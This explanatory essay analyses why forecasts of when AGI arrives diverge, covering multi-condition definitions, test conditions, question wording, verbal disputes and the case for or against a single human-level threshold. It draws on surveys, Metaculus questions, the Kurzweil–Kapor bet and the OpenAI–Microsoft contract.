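The rule doesn't apply to most pairs of rows in the table, because neither criterion guarantees the other. One example is Kurzweil and Kapor's test and the "long, informed, adversarial" test on Metaculus. The Metaculus test requires all its judges and human foils to be experts on how AI systems fail, which should make it harder, but its pass mark is lower. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the foils, so with five foils it has to beat only one. In the wager, it has to match or beat two foils out of three. A machine could therefore pass either test and fail the other, so logic alone doesn't settle which will be passed first.

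Many definitions of AGI combine several conditions, and a machine meets such a definition only once it has met every condition. Suppose that machines acquire ten abilities in 2024, 2025, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2033, 2038 and 2047. People who knew all these dates in advance would still give different dates for AGI if they disagreed about how many of the abilities it requires.

| Abilities required | Date of AGI |
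|---|---|
| Any one | 2024 |
| Half | 2027 |
| Eight of ten | 2033 |
| Nine of ten | 2038 |
| All ten | 2047 |

A person who requires half of the ten abilities gives a date 20 years earlier than a person who requires all ten, even though they agree on the facts. The tenth ability accounts for nine of those years.

The same news can also affect these people's forecasts differently. If the four abilities due between 2028 and 2038 all arrived in 2027, the "nine of ten" date would move from 2038 to 2027, but the "all ten" date would stay at 2047. Someone with a strict definition can therefore be impressed by a new model and have no reason to change their forecast.

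When the dates are uncertain, a long list of conditions delays the median further. If four unrelated conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of being met by 2030, the chance that machines will have met them all by then is only one in 16. For an even chance of meeting all four, each condition would need a probability of about 84 per cent. If a single breakthrough would satisfy all four at once, the chance of meeting them all would be 50 per cent. The median date for a whole list is therefore never earlier than the latest median for any condition on it, and is usually later.

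### Five sources of spread

Two dates can differ because of what the definition covers, what level of performance it requires, how people test for that level, how the question is worded, or what the forecasters believe about progress.

Coverage means which abilities or events count. The Automated Coder only has to be good at software engineering, while HLMI covers every task. The height of the bar means how much is required. A definition based on the median professional and one based on the 90th-percentile professional may cover exactly the same work but require different levels of skill. Similarly, Kurzweil could have dated his Singularity about ten years earlier by lowering his factor of a billion to a million.

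Test conditions can change the result even when everyone agrees on the ability and the threshold, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers have no access to the software behind the higher score.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly reports that AI could easily deceive people in a simple conversation test, but that a more structured test with two chats side by side made the differences clearer. But having two chats isn't enough by itself, since Jones and Bergen's judges also had them and still picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people.

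The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the definition stays the same. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for HLMI was earlier among people who named years than among people who estimated its chance of arriving within set periods.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give dates for the Automated Coder that are two years apart because they hold different beliefs about progress. Such beliefs include views on money, chips, algorithms and how much machines will speed up AI research.

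### Pairs of dates from the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date for AGI than AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, although HLMI also includes physical work. The two groups may have different beliefs about progress, and the two dates alone don't show how much of the difference comes from those beliefs and how much from the definitions.

When one person gives two different dates on the same day, their beliefs about chips and money are the same for both, so the difference must come from the criteria or the questions. The next table applies this reasoning to the pairs of dates from earlier sections.

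| Forecaster | Earlier date | Later date | Gap | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 and 1952 | Five-minute game: about 2000 | No questions barred: 2052 at the earliest | At least 52 years | Test conditions |
| Kurzweil | One human mind: 2029 | Singularity: 2045 | 16 years | Coverage |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI: 2047 | FAOL: 2116 | 69 years | Wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | HLMI: 2042 | FAOL: 2098 | 56 years | Wording |
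| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI, naming years: 2040 | HLMI, estimating chances: 2057 | 17 years | Wording |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Weakly general AI: August 2028 | First general AI system: October 2032 | 4 years | Coverage |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Automated Coder: early 2032 | AI matching top experts: January 2035 | 3 years | Coverage |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Superintelligence: about mid-2029 | 1 year | Coverage |
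| Median expert, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2030 | AGI: 2050 | 20 years | Coverage |
| Median superforecaster, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks: 2028 | AGI: 2047 | 19 years | Coverage |
| Roodman's model | Growth of 30% a year: 2043 | Infinite output: 2047 | 4 years | Height of the bar |

The beliefs behind the two forecasts in each of these pairs are only roughly the same. Turing made his two forecasts about 15 months apart and may have become less optimistic during the last eight of those months, so the change in the test may not explain the whole 52-year difference between them. Different users may have answered the two Metaculus questions. AI Impacts did put its two questions to different researchers, but it chose at random which researchers got which question.

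Some pairs of dates differ for more than one reason. Kurzweil's Singularity covers all machine intelligence rather than a single mind, and it also sets a very high bar. The harder Metaculus question requires a system to hold a longer conversation and assemble a model car, though the car is probably the bigger obstacle.

The experts put 20 years between AI completing eight-hour software tasks and AGI, the largest gap that appears to come from a difference in what the milestones cover. Both gaps between HLMI and FAOL are much larger, but they are the worst evidence of how much definitions matter, because the definitions imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. A reader who knew only those two dates would greatly overestimate how much difference a careful choice of definition makes.

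The choice of definition also changes the date less when the forecaster expects faster progress. In the invented example, suppose progress doubles in speed from the start of 2026, so that each later ability takes half as long to arrive. The date for half the abilities moves from 2027 to mid-2026, and the date for all ten moves from 2047 to mid-2036, so the gap falls from 20 years to ten. The definition therefore matters less to someone who expects an intelligence explosion than to someone who expects slow, uneven progress.

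### Restating the disagreement without the word

Two people who argue about whether AGI has arrived may disagree about what machines can do, about what "AGI" means, or about both. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. To check for this, he suggests banning the word and seeing whether they can still state a disagreement.

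If two people disagree about whether a man is a murderer, banning the word "murderer" probably leaves them arguing about whether he stabbed someone. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, banning "planet" may show that they agree on its size, its orbit and everything else about it. When each side has its own definition, Chalmers recommends replacing the word with two numbered terms, one for each definition, and asking both people about each. He presents this as a rule of thumb, not a proof. It can fail when a word, perhaps "good", expresses an idea so basic that nobody can state the disagreement without it. "AGI" is unlikely to be such a word, since people can describe the tasks they have in mind.

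Yudkowsky had given similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. One person says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and another says it doesn't. Once they stop using "sound", the first talks about vibrations in the air and the second about someone hearing them, and they have nothing left to argue about. Yudkowsky also warns against substituting a synonym, so replacing "AGI" with "human-level AI" would achieve little, and the speakers should instead describe what they expect to see.

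He thought the same exercise could expose false agreement. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether artificial intelligence would exist in thirty years, and would congratulate one another on agreeing. If they had to describe that future without the term "artificial intelligence", they might find that they expected very different things.

Brockman and Huang seem to be an example of this. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang said AGI had already been achieved, but he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. By September, both were saying that AGI was here or nearly here, and the headlines alone would not have shown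 how different their standards had been.

A dispute over Huang's earlier claim could also be only about the word "AGI". A critic might reply that AGI can't exist because no machine could build a company like Nvidia. We can use "AGI₁" for an agent that can create the app and "AGI₂" for agents that can build Nvidia. Huang put the odds of 100,000 agents of the first kind building Nvidia at "0%", so he and the critic agree that AGI₂ doesn't exist. If the critic accepts that an agent could create the app, they also agree about AGI₁ and differ only on what to call "AGI". If the critic doubts that any agent could create it, they disagree about what agents can do. Huang gave no definition in September, so we can't assume he meant the same thing then.

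Brockman and Marcus would still disagree if they settled on a definition of "AGI". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He expected it to do best where results are easy to verify, as in mathematics. The dispute is roughly over whether AI will soon be able to do almost any task an office worker does on a computer, including tasks with no answer key. Brockman expects that it will, while Marcus thinks the industry has wrongly bet about a trillion dollars on something like that being close. They would therefore expect different results from a trial of ordinary office assignments.

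The argument over the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues is partly about what AGI means and partly about how well the models cope outside benchmarks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world, which they say has always been central to the idea of AGI. The historical evidence for that last point is mixed. The book that popularised the term required a system to solve kinds of problem that were unknown when it was built, but Gubrud's earlier definition was about replacing people in industry and war.

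Some experts don't accept any of the available definitions. Johnson, whom ACS interviewed, doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject any confident answer, whether yes or no.

### When the word itself matters

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, points out that the natural response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Chalmers makes an exception when something important depends on the word. Two lawyers who agree on every fact may still have to argue about whether an act counts as murder, or about what a word in a contract means.

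A dispute merely about what "AGI" means could once have affected large payments from OpenAI to Microsoft. According to Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once it was judged to have reached AGI. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the agreement so that the payments run through 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology can do. Brockman told reporters at Astra's launch that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

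### Whether to keep a single human threshold

In *The next Turing tests*, published in *Science* in August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues propose to stop measuring AI against people. They argue that the Turing test's focus on humanlike intelligence still influences how people talk about AGI and superintelligence, even though researchers largely abandoned the test as a benchmark years ago.

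*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes three standpoints proposed as alternatives. "Diversity" concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. "Partnership" concerns whether working with AI makes people more capable in the long run or leaves them dependent on it and less skilled. "Systemicity" concerns whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole.

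A hospital choosing translation software for patients shows the appeal of the first standpoint. It needs to know whether the software translates medical terms correctly and flags uncertain translations. Knowing whether the software had reached human level across all intellectual work would hardly help the hospital choose.

Hernández-Orallo took a more radical view of measurement in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), arguing that machines should replace people both as the things to imitate and as the judges.

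Other critics doubt that any single level can describe a mind. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said at a 2025 conference in Cambridge that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only trade-offs (Forward, 2025, *Imitation and Intelligence*). She thinks current AI is good at reaching a set goal but lacks the curiosity and play through which children learn.

*From Imitation to Insight* (Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl) reports a related point that the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths made at the same conference. Language models tend to do better when a task was common in their training data, and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model. This is a good reason to publish a profile of abilities instead of a total score, but the profile can still include human scores for comparison.

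Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), are more concerned about incentives. They argue that testing for superhuman performance without human help pushes developers towards replacing people, and that researchers should evaluate teams of people and machines instead. If they are right, developers should change their goal, but someone worried about machines replacing people still has a reason to measure how close machines are to being able to do so.

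Some objections to the Turing test don't apply to other comparisons between machines and people. Communications of the ACM reported that researchers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 argued for retiring the test because people are too easily fooled. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. This objection applies to using untrained people as judges, but not to a criterion such as HLMI, which compares the work of machines with the work of people.

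The case for keeping a threshold is practical. Kurzweil and Kapor can't settle their $20,000 bet with a profile of strengths and weaknesses. A contract must specify when a payment stops, and a law must specify which systems it applies to. Countries let people vote at 18 because officials need a rule they can apply, even though nobody's judgement suddenly improves at that age. "Does this system empower people?" may be a better question than "Is it human-level?", but a referee would find it harder to answer.

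People have also found the human comparison useful without treating it as an exam. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took Turing's proposal as a definition of the problem, which was to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. According to the paper, they never considered holding practical Turing tests, and the contests of the 1990s turned an aim for the field into a competition.

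These are good reasons to have thresholds, but much weaker reasons to have only one, or to set it at human level across all abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their threshold with a calendar date. A bet about programming can use the Automated Coder as its threshold, and a law to protect office workers could depend on how much office work machines can do. Neither the bet nor the law would depend on whether the same machines could assemble a model car.
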